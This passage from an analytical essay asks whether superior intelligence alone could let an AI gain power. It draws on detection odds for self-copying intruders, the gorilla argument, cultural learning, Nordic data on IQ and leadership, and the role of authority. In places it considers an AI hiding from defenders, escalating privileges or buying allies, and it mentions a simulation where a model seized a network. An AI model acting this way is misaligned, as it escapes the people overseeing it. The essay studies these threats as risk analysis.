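A system trying to gain power from a small start would have to keep what it gained for months or years while people tried to take it back. Existing tests provide much more evidence about whether a system can make gains than about whether it can keep them. In the Security Institute's simulation, a run ended once the model had taken over the network, and nobody tried to remove it. The vending trials lasted much longer, up to a simulated year, but the agents had their owners' permission throughout, so nobody was trying to stop them.

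Small differences in the daily risk of detection matter a lot over such periods. An intruder that defenders have a 1% chance of finding on any given day has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the intruder has about a 69% chance of lasting that long. More intelligence might well lower the daily risk, but pursuing its goals would raise the system's risk, since owners tend to notice when someone moves money or runs large amounts of computation. We can't infer the true rate of detection from public incidents, because they exclude intruders that nobody has found.

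An intruder that copies itself can keep spreading even if every copy is eventually removed, as long as each one starts more than one new copy on average before defenders remove it. Simple malicious programs already do this. The Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, infected millions of computers and remained on many of them for years, but this did not make its creators powerful. A capable AI model would also be harder to hide than a worm because it needs far more memory and computing power, and a single repair could stop all copies that rely on the same flaw.

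Even a successful intruder may gain less than their access seems to offer if other people can refuse or reverse their orders. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its credentials to order 35 transfers, worth about $951 million, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million, and refused the rest. Bangladesh's central bank recovered $20 million that had gone to Sri Lanka, but about $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of that was never returned.

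## Human dominance over other animals

The best-known argument that superior intelligence is enough to gain power compares people's future position with that of gorillas today. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but they survive only where people let them. Just over a thousand mountain gorillas remain, and their future depends largely on how Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo manage a few parks. In a 2015 interview with NPR, Bostrom attributed human power over other animals to intelligence, and said that machines more intelligent than us could also be very powerful relative to us.

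1. Humans dominate gorillas.
2. They do so because humans are more intelligent.
3. A machine could exceed human intelligence by a similarly large margin.

The conclusion is that such a machine could dominate humans.

Nobody disputes that humans dominate gorillas, but the second premise's claim that they do so because of their intelligence is harder to assess. It might mean that individual humans' greater intelligence was enough to give our species its power, or that intelligence was necessary but led to dominance only in combination with other things, such as large numbers and a very long time. The claim that superior intelligence is sufficient for power needs the first reading, because on the second a machine would also need those other things or some substitute for them.

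The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the argument from human dominance generalises from one case. Chimpanzees are surely more intelligent than the leopards that share parts of their range in Africa, yet leopards quite often kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the landscape to suit themselves. The post's author, who admits he or she is not an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a region controls it. If there is no such pattern, human dominance needs some explanation beyond greater intelligence.

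In *Better without AI*, quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, David Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He says technologies that made a big difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he credits cultural evolution rather than any rise in innate intelligence. Chapman understates how powerful early humans were. Long before farming began about 12,000 years ago, people had fire and spears, hunted mammoths and had settled most of the world, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. But he is right that most of the growth in human power is recent. There were probably only a few million people when farming began. There are now more than eight billion, compared with perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees at most, and human brains have not grown since then.

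### Knowledge that accumulates

The main rival explanation, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich defends in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is that humans dominate because they pass on knowledge and improve it over many generations. People copy others, choosing whom to copy by signs such as success, age and prestige. Some make small improvements, by insight or by accident, and the next generation starts from the improved version. Over time, a group develops tools and techniques that none of its members could have invented alone. According to Gervet's notes on the book, once humans began accumulating knowledge this way, natural selection favoured people who were better at learning from others, and the resulting interaction between genes and culture has driven human evolution for about two million years.

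Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich extended this account to invention in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). They argue that new ideas mostly recombine existing ones, so the rate of innovation depends on how many people a society connects, how accurately they learn from each other and how much variety it tolerates. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a similar point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They think the crucial difference between Newton and Archimedes is that Newton lived later and had more previous work to build on.

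Some of Henrich's evidence comes from European explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek on their way back from crossing Australia. The local Yandruwandha people ate fish and nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground into flour. The explorers ate nardoo too, but probably missed part of the preparation that makes it safe. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the two men grew weaker on it and died. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha until a search party found him. In the Arctic, none of the 129 men on Sir John Franklin's expedition returned after ice trapped their ships in 1846 near King William Island, where Netsilik Inuit raised families.

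These are imperfect tests, because the men were ill and desperate, and a hundred sailors need far more food than a small band of hunters. But there is no reason to think the explorers were less intelligent than the people around them, and their intelligence did not make up for the knowledge they lacked in the few weeks or months they had. Roald Amundsen did much better on the same island, where he spent nearly two years from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to dress and build snow houses, and later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage. He was a capable learner with willing teachers, and he learned in two years what had taken the Netsilik many generations to work out.

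### Population and tool kits

If accumulation explains human power, larger and better-connected groups ought to have better technology. Henrich turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2004 to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do worse than their teacher, but a few do better, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who does. If N people are learning, average skill changes in each generation by

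Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, and β is how widely learners vary. Skills that are hard to copy have a larger α. Skill grows only if the number of learners, N, exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). The group needs about 620 learners to avoid losing the skill if α/β is 7, and about 4,550 if it is 9.

Individual ability also matters a lot in the formula, even though the theory seems to give it little weight. If everyone became somewhat better at copying, so that α/β fell from 9 to 7, a group about a seventh of the size could keep the same skill.

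Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested the link between population and technology on ten Pacific island groups at around the time of early European contact. They counted the tools each group used for catching sea creatures and the parts in each tool. According to Ridley's newspaper column about the study, a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one point, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Larger populations had more tools and more complex ones. Kline and Boyd concluded that populations with similar mental abilities can leave very different archaeological records. However, the number of tools was far from proportional to population. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had about 250 times the population of the smallest group but only several times as many tools.

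Later researchers have disputed both the model and the finding. Read (2012) reanalysed data from Tasmania, the Arctic and Oceania in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* and reached the opposite conclusion to Kline and Boyd. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) objected in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the best expert available. The effect of population size disappeared when learners in the model copied only a same-sex parent. They also questioned the Tasmanian example, because the only tools that Tasmanians are known to have given up were bone points, which were easier to make than the woven baskets and seaworthy canoes they kept making.

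Vaesen and colleagues then found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause. Kline and Boyd's study and one of small-scale farming and herding societies supported the population account. The other six did not, and four of those found that tool complexity was related only to environmental risk, with people making more elaborate tools where a failed hunt is more dangerous. Neither supporting study controlled for specialisation, which lets people in larger societies spend more time practising fewer skills.

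An experiment with paper planes also went against the population account. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), planes flew further over successive generations when each participant could learn from one earlier maker, but did not improve when participants could learn from two or four. The paper suggests that having more planes to study may have overloaded people's working memory. A short laboratory task is very different from a society building canoes, but the result is a reason not to assume that more minds always produce better technology.

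The claim that population size alone drives technology is therefore weak. But the broader cultural explanation does not depend on it, since the critics do not dispute that the Tasmanians learned to build canoes from other Tasmanians.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Comparing apes with young children, who have had little education, is one way to separate the contributions of culture from those of the brain. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a tool that would work, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what another person was looking at or trying to do.

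If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better across the board. They didn't.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

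Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, which then help them acquire most of their other distinctive abilities. But the children also did better than the apes on physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause before acting, so Herrmann's team allows that humans might instead have a general gift for understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts.

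The tests have important limits. People designed and ran them, which may favour children, although Herrmann and colleagues say that earlier studies found no significant effect of using human partners. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers who tied with them on the physical tasks had already matched much older animals. The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in physical reasoning. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes in most respects. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If a test barely separates monkeys from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that they reason equally well.

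The gap in social learning is much harder to explain away, and it clarifies the second premise of the gorilla argument. If intelligence includes skill at learning, then the toddlers' greater ability to copy a solution after one demonstration made them more intelligent than the apes in the way that matters most for accumulating culture. A defender of the argument can therefore accept Herrmann and colleagues' result and still say that intelligence explains human dominance. But the relevant ability would be learning from others, and its value depends on others knowing something useful.

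### Groups and their members

Patel thinks that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues in *Hive Mind* (2015) that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to its wealth. Jones estimates that one extra IQ point goes with roughly 1% higher wages for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average goes with roughly 6% higher output per person.

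Jones's explanation is that much of the benefit of intelligence goes to other people. More intelligent people save more, vote for better policies and cooperate more readily, so their neighbours do better too. Part of his evidence comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. He compared experiments at many American universities and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain grew powerful partly because it had many people like him.

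The data on countries are much less reliable than these numbers make them look. Many of the studies use estimates from *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002) by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81. They filled in the rest from the averages of neighbouring or similar countries. Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas (2010) reviewed tests from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average of about 82 against British norms, where Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. They also found no consistent rule in which studies Lynn and Vanhanen left out.

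Defenders of the group-level claim reply that results on international school tests, which come from better samples, also predict economic growth. This addresses much of the sampling problem but doesn't settle whether higher scores cause growth. Richer countries have better schools, nutrition and health care, all of which raise test scores, so some of the correlation must come from wealth raising scores, and we can't tell how much from comparisons between countries.

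If Jones is right, his finding counts against the simplest form of the claim that superior intelligence is enough to gain power. A very intelligent agent working alone would, like Trevithick, create benefits that mostly went to others, and some of them would be its rivals. It would need a way to keep more of the gains, perhaps by working with many copies of itself.

### The threshold and the written record

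Defenders of the gorilla argument can reply that accumulating culture itself requires intelligence. MacLean (2016) distinguishes how accumulated culture has changed human thinking from how humans became such cultural animals in the first place, and even a perfect answer to the first question would leave the second open.

Apes raised among people provide some evidence on this. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home almost as a child, but she learned to say only about four words. Chimpanzees have little control over their voices, so sign language is a fairer test. Washoe, whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught to sign from 1966, learned about 130 signs in her first few years of training. Most six-year-old children know thousands of words. Both chimpanzees had human teachers and lived among people, but they could not take in much of the culture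 around them.

The explorers' human brains were not enough without the local culture, and Washoe's access to a culture was not enough without a human brain. Human brains and culture may also have developed together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo animals from two species, one sociable in the wild and the other more solitary. The sociable species was better at solving problems, as one would expect if a long history of learning from others also favours individuals who think well for themselves.

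An AI system may not have to wait for a culture to accumulate, because it can start with ours. Developers train language models on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* calls this a "culture overhang" and doubts that a model trained in 1950, before there was an internet to learn from, would have achieved much. Like Amundsen, an AI that can absorb this record learns from others, but from far more of them. That humans needed thousands of generations is therefore a poor reason to expect a machine to take as long.

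The written record has gaps, though. Burke and Wills had seen the flour the Yandruwandha made and still got the preparation wrong, and people have never written down much of the skill used in laboratories and factories. Even a machine that had read everything people know would only match their collective knowledge. It might notice connections that no human reader has made, because no human has read it all, but to get far ahead of people it would have to add new knowledge.

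Another commenter goes further and argues that no machine could surpass humans the way humans surpass chimpanzees, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't, and humans already do. Barak and Edelman make a similar argument from computer science. Any computing system above a fairly low threshold can in principle compute anything that any other computer can, limited only by time and memory. They suggest that humans crossed a comparable threshold long ago and see no good reason to assume that AI will cross a second one.

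Humans and AIs could both be past the threshold and still be very unequal in practice. One participant in the same discussion imagines waking for one day a month while everyone else carries on, and expects to be completely lost after a few such days. If a civilisation of AIs accumulated knowledge thirty times faster than people, it could leave them behind without any new kind of thinking. Some human societies have also dominated others because they had accumulated more technology, with no difference in brains. But on Barak and Edelman's reasoning, the speed of an AI civilisation would depend on how much hardware it had.

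The gorilla argument is more convincing if its second premise is changed to say that humans dominate because they can learn what others know and add to it, and have had a very long time to do so. This version gives good reason for concern about a machine that learns from the human record much better than people do and has the time and computing power to extend it. It also provides an example of dominance from a small start, since early humans had no more land or wealth than other apes. The example tells us less about an AI with only a foothold, because early humans did not start at a disadvantage to other apes, and no other ape could have recognised the threat.

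## Intelligence and power among people

Researchers can measure how intelligence and power are related among people alive today. The objection that the smartest people rarely rule is a claim about this relationship, but people usually support it with anecdotes about presidents and physicists. Much of the best evidence comes from the Nordic countries, where for decades the armed forces tested most young men for military service, and researchers have linked the results to the men's later careers.

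### Conscripts who became politicians and chief executives

In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the military's test results for Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 to lists of everyone who had run for municipal or national office. The men took the test at 18 or 19. It covered problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability, and the military scored it on a nine-point scale, where 5 covers the middle 20% of men and 9 the top 4%. The average was 5.1, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1.9. Psychologists then interviewed men who had scored at least 5 and gave them a leadership score from 1 to 9 for traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

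| Swedish men, 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

Mayors were about 0.6 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, heads of large firms about 0.8 and doctors about 1.2.

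So the people who run Sweden's towns and companies are cleverer than average but less clever than its doctors. Barak and Edelman attribute this to the longer planning horizon of leaders' decisions, but the leadership scores suggest another explanation. Although the academics' low scores fit the stereotype of clever people who can't lead, the doctors scored about as well as the mayors on leadership and much better on cognitive ability. A lack of either trait therefore probably didn't keep most doctors from becoming mayors. Medical schools also select students largely by their grades, while mayors don't have to pass an exam.

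The same data contain good evidence that intelligence helps people gain office. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled six elections from 1991 to 2010, in which politicians scored slightly higher than in the 2011 figures. The average cognitive score was 5.6 for candidates who ran for a municipal council and lost, 6.0 for those who won a seat, 6.4 for mayors and 6.7 for members of parliament. In 96% of municipalities, the elected politicians outscored the average resident. These results contradict some economic models, which predict that able people will avoid politics because they give up more income by entering it.

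Family background explains only a small part of this. The gap in scores between elected politicians and their own siblings was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the population. Siblings usually start with similar money and connections, so this comparison comes close to measuring the effect of intelligence with resources held fixed. Politicians from poorer families also stood out more from their own social class than politicians from richer families did, as one would expect if ability can partly make up for a poor start. But a poor start was only a mild disadvantage. Swedish parties pay for most campaigning, largely with public money, so a candidate from a poor family does not have to match a rich rival's spending.

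Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the same military tests in *Are CEOs born leaders?* to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large Swedish company (one with at least 10 billion kronor in assets, or about $1.3 billion) was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability. Only 17% of these heads were in the top 4%. An earlier estimate by Jonathan Wai suggested that 38.6% of chief executives at the 500 largest American companies were probably in the top 1%. But Wai inferred this from the universities they had attended, and money and connections also help people get into those universities.

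The psychologists' interview score was the best predictor of which men would become chief executives, followed by cognitive ability and then height. Chief executives therefore do not fit Patel's guess that extreme power may correlate even more weakly with abstract reasoning than with height, though most of them do not have extreme power.

When Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, the median head of a large company was in the top 5%. Yet more than a hundred times as many men in corporate management had a better combination and did not become head of a large company during the seven years, partly because there are few such jobs. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem to be necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

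Family firms show how ownership can substitute for ability. Their chief executives scored lower than those of non-family firms, especially when they belonged to the founding family but had not founded the firm. Founders are a more useful comparison for the sufficiency claim, because many of them had built a large business from a small one. They scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations below the chief executives of non-family firms, so growing a company did not require scores that were unusually high for a chief executive.

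### Ability among the highest earners

Earnings are a rough proxy for power, but they let researchers study far more people than hold high office. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. In the same research, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023).

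One explanation is that luck matters most for the very highest incomes. If some jobs pay steadily according to ability, within a narrow range, while others pay mostly according to luck, with a few people earning enormous amounts, the highest earners will come mainly from the second group. They may be less able on average than the people just below them. Similarly, Keuschnigg and colleagues expected a plateau because they thought social background and early success, which makes later success easier, dominate at the top. One of the researchers told the University of Amsterdam (2023) that luck probably plays a major role.

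Pay can also rise because of the industry someone works in. In *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart*, Böhm and colleagues found that wages in finance had risen sharply over several decades, but found no evidence that its workers had become more talented, either on average or at the top. Adams and colleagues similarly attribute only about a tenth of the extra pay of large-company chief executives to the three traits they measured.

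Later work in Finland and Norway did not find the plateau. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), an economics blog post, reproduces the abstract of a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö, who used records of more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation higher than the bottom 1%. Average ability rose most steeply near the top of the income distribution. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

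In Finland, people with similar incomes still differ a lot in test scores. In an early draft of *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found that 29% of the top 1% of earners had the highest of the nine possible scores. The average test percentile was 80 for men in the top 1% of earners and 68 for those at the 90th percentile. Someone who knew only that a man was in the top 1% could be confident that he was cleverer than average, but would have little reason to think him brilliant.

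Terviö couldn't explain why Sweden differed. He suggested that the two countries might divide income between work and capital differently, or that future top earners in Sweden might have tried less hard on the test. The blogger persistentruminator suggests in *IQ & Income* that the Swedish plateau may largely disappear later in men's careers. But Terviö found no plateau even though he measured earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, which he says is the range the Swedish study used.

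The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger, so the plateau now looks like a poor basis for a general claim that higher intelligence stops bringing higher pay above a modest level. But none of these studies covers extreme wealth well. Statistics Finland replaces wages in the top 1% with a single typical value for that group, which hides the difference between a well-paid surgeon and the head of a multinational company. Wage data also leave out income from assets, which makes up much of the income of the very rich.

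### Leaders and the people they lead

Psychologists have studied leadership more directly, mostly in much smaller groups than a country. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Leaders and candidates for leadership usually vary less in intelligence than people in general, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.27. Earlier estimates had been considerably higher. The correlation was stronger when studies measured intelligence by other people's impressions rather than by written tests, so part of the link may be that people who seem clever also seem like leaders.

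A leader might also be too clever for the group. Dean Simonton proposed in 1985 that followers find it hard to understand a leader who thinks far ahead of them, and that the best level of intelligence for a leader is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2017), John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested this on 379 mid-level managers. The managers took an intelligence test, and colleagues rated how effectively they led. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell.

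If this effect were strong and general, it would be a serious problem for the idea that more intelligence brings more power. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) looked for such downsides in four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, comparing ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. Most outcomes improved steadily with ability or barely changed with it. Curves with a peak or a plateau explained only about 0.1% more of the variation than straight lines, and these small effects often did not replicate in other samples. Brown and his colleagues found no level above which extra ability stopped helping.

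The two results are compatible, because a manager can get worse ratings from subordinates and still have a better career. The study by Antonakis and colleagues is also small, so few of its 379 managers will have scored far above the peak. The study by Brown and colleagues is much larger but still provides little evidence about extreme power, because a sample of 48,558 people has only about a 5% chance of including the most powerful person in a million.

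Simonton's explanation doesn't easily apply to an AI. He argues that highly intelligent leaders lose influence because they explain themselves poorly to people who think more slowly. An AI that understood its audience well could give simpler explanations, as good teachers do.

### What a correlation of 0.3 implies

Most of these findings suggest that intelligence and high position are modestly correlated. We should therefore expect cases in which physicists take orders from much less gifted politicians.

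Suppose that intelligence and power are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.3, slightly above the corrected estimate by Judge and colleagues. The best guess for someone's intelligence is then 0.3 times their power, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The most powerful person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in power, so we should expect their intelligence to be 0.3 × 4.75 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations above average. This is an IQ of about 121 on the usual scale, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

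| Correlation between intelligence and power | Expected IQ of the most powerful person in a million |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 136 |
| 0.7 | 150 |

Individuals vary a lot around these averages. With a correlation of 0.3, there is about a two-thirds chance that the most powerful person in a million has an IQ between 107 and 136. The chance that this person is also at the one-in-a-million level for intelligence is about 1 in 4,000, so the most powerful person should almost never be the most intelligent.

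Intelligence still helps a great deal in this example. Someone with an IQ of 130 is about seven times as likely as the average person to be among the most powerful one-millionth of people, and someone with an IQ of 160 is nearly 100 times as likely. But the second person's chance is still only about 1 in 10,000, so nearly all people with that IQ will never have much power. Critics who point to powerless geniuses and people who say intelligence is a large advantage could therefore both be right.

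The Swedish figures fit a correlation of about this size. Sweden has 349 members of parliament among about 7.5 million adults, or roughly one in 21,000. If they were the 349 most powerful people in Sweden, they would average about 4.1 standard deviations above the mean in power. Their cognitive scores averaged 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation would be about 0.2 or slightly lower. Some bankers, mayors and chief executives surely have more power than most members of parliament, which would make the correlation higher. The same method applied to the Finnish and Norwegian earnings figures gives a correlation of just under 0.4.

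These calculations assume that the relationship between intelligence and power is equally strong at every level, but the evidence for this is mixed. The most powerful people would be less clever than the formula predicts if the Swedish plateau were typical, and cleverer if ability rises faster near the top, as in Finland and Norway.

### From people to machines

The fact that the smartest people rarely rule is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that intelligence helps people gain power. It could still be a good objection to the claim that intelligence alone is enough, because even people with one-in-a-million intelligence usually end up with ordinary power. Whether this tells us anything about a superintelligence depends on how far we can extend the pattern beyond humans.

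Suppose the linear relationship between intelligence and power continues beyond the human range. With a correlation of 0.3, an agent would need to be about 16 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence before we should expect it to match the most powerful person in a million. That is an IQ of about 340. But IQ only ranks people, and among about eight billion people the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195, so there is nobody to compare an agent above that with.

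The bigger problem is that very different curves can look almost identical within the human range. On the straight line, someone two standard deviations above the mean in intelligence should be 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in power. A second curve could start with the same slope but slowly level off at 1.5. Within two standard deviations of the mean, the two predictions differ by no more than 0.03, which would be hard to notice in most studies of careers. For an agent 20 standard deviations above the mean, the line predicts 6, about the level of the most powerful person in a billion, while the curve predicts 1.5, which is less than many mayors have. A third curve could bend upwards and predict total dominance.

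The tests make this harder to settle because they distinguish poorly among the brightest people. The top Swedish score covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a good engineering student can get the same score as the country's finest mathematician. The scores can't show whether extra ability beyond that point brings more power. There is no evidence in either direction about agents far more intelligent than any human.

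Believers in the sufficiency claim and sceptics can reasonably disagree about which curve is more plausible, but they have to argue their case on other grounds, such as how much remains to be discovered and how much of what an agent wants depends on other people.

The tests also leave out abilities that matter for power. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) finds that extraverted people do worse in education on average but better in the labour market, so a school-like test would miss part of what makes them successful. A superintelligence would, by definition, also have the abilities these tests miss. When Adams and colleagues added the interview score and height to cognitive ability, the median head of a large company moved from the top 17% to the top 5%, which suggests that narrow tests understate how unusual successful people are.

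Even this broader ability was not enough by itself. For every person who ran a large company, more than a hundred managers had better traits.

Human data may also understate the link between intelligence and power because many clever people never try to gain power. According to Science Norway, Samuli Knüpfer and his co-authors think many of the smartest people may find that a chief executive's good pay does not make up for the pressure and uncertainty of the job. An AI with ambitious goals might have no such reluctance.

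The Swedish elections offer a partial test, because everyone on a ballot had at least agreed to stand. Candidates who won council seats outscored those who did not by 0.4 points on the nine-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations, so intelligence was only a modest advantage even among people who had shown some interest in office. But many candidates far down a party's list stand as a favour to the party and don't expect to win. The test also compares people at one moment, whereas an ambitious agent could keep trying for decades.

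However, intelligence might help an AI less than it helps a person, because much of the advantage of able people in these studies came from others who chose to promote them. Dal Bó and colleagues find signs that Swedish parties move more competent candidates up their lists, whatever their social class, and company boards usually look for ability when they hire a chief executive. An AI that began with only a network connection could not stand for parliament or apply for a seat on a board, and many people who would promote a clever colleague would refuse to promote a clever machine. The AI would have to win people's acceptance, act through people who already had it, or find a kind of power that does not require it.

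## Authority and coalitions

Signing an order or moving money between accounts has an effect because other people accept that the person has the right to do it. This kind of power is called authority, and a very intelligent newcomer starts with none. Anyone who claims that intelligence alone leads to power therefore needs to explain how the newcomer could acquire authority or do without it.

### Power that other people grant

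In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as "his present means to obtain some future apparent good". He separated natural power, such as unusual strength or prudence, from instrumental power, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people gain through natural power or luck. On this division, intelligence is a natural power and authority an instrumental one. Hobbes thought the greatest human power was that of many people who have agreed to unite behind one person.

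Patel similarly argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us about power because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Diplomacy is an odd example, since its players win by making and breaking alliances. But players of both games start with roughly equal forces and command pieces that cannot disobey.

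*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* uses "keyholder" power to mean power that comes from holding credentials that institutions accept. A billionaire is powerful because banks and companies respond to his signature, passwords and identity documents, and they do so only because someone set them up that way. Reasoning alone is little help in guessing some of these credentials. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10^21 possible values, so an attacker who tried a trillion a second would need about 50 years on average to find it. A clever attacker would look for a software flaw or a careless employee instead. The essay therefore describes intelligence as an ability to "escalate privilege", a computer security term for gaining access that nobody granted.

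Stolen credentials work best when a machine checks them, because people can stop obeying at any time. In August 1991, the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB tried to seize power while holding President Gorbachev at his holiday home. Together they formally commanded the army, the police and the security service. But many soldiers and officers would not act against the crowds in Moscow, a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

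High intelligence can also make people less willing to grant authority. The essay's author suggests that voters often prefer a leader with simple, firm principles to a schemer because they can more easily check whether that leader will serve their interests. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys research on dictators, who often give loyalists jobs that require competence. A very capable minister may run the ministry better, but would also be better at organising a coup. Anyone who believed an AI was far cleverer than people would have a similar reason to keep it away from important decisions.

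Competition pushes people to give AI systems authority, because companies and armies that let these systems make decisions may do better than those that don't. An AI might then receive much of its authority from people who know it is an AI. This would be a path to power, but it would depend on what the AI's owners chose to give it.

The essay's author suspects that a large enough advantage in intelligence would allow sudden jumps in power, but isn't sure that any individual has made such a drastic jump since people began to allocate resources by rights and permissions. The author thinks that how fast someone's power grows depends mostly on how much they already have. Experience may mislead both world leaders and the people who worry most about superintelligence. World leaders know the value of authority well, but have only seen people with human intelligence try to get around it. Many of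 the people who worry most are outsiders and self-taught researchers, who may underestimate authority.

### How the weak restrain the strong

Hobbes argued that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else, because even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. The argument assumes that people are roughly equal. Hobbes thought the differences between people were too small for anyone to claim a benefit that others could not claim too, and that their minds were even more equal than their bodies. A superintelligence would break that assumption, though it might still face a very large number of opponents acting together.

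The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that nomadic foragers usually have no powerful leaders because the rest of the group prevents anyone from becoming one. They mock a man who gives orders, ignore him, move away from him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy", since the weaker members together dominate the strongest. Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, found that they belittled the meat a successful hunter brought back to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief. Lee also recorded that one community joined together to kill a man who had killed several people.

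These groups were small enough for everyone to notice who was becoming too powerful, and their poisoned arrows let a weak man kill a strong one from a distance. The restraint also broke down in much of the world after people took up farming, because rulers could use stored grain to pay soldiers and officials. An AI that worked through many rented computers would be harder to notice and reach than an arrogant hunter, and if it had money, it could pay people to take its side.

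### Who ends up in the ruling coalition

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, worked out mathematically which coalitions hold together when no law protects their members from each other. The *Review of Economic Studies* published a version of the paper in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

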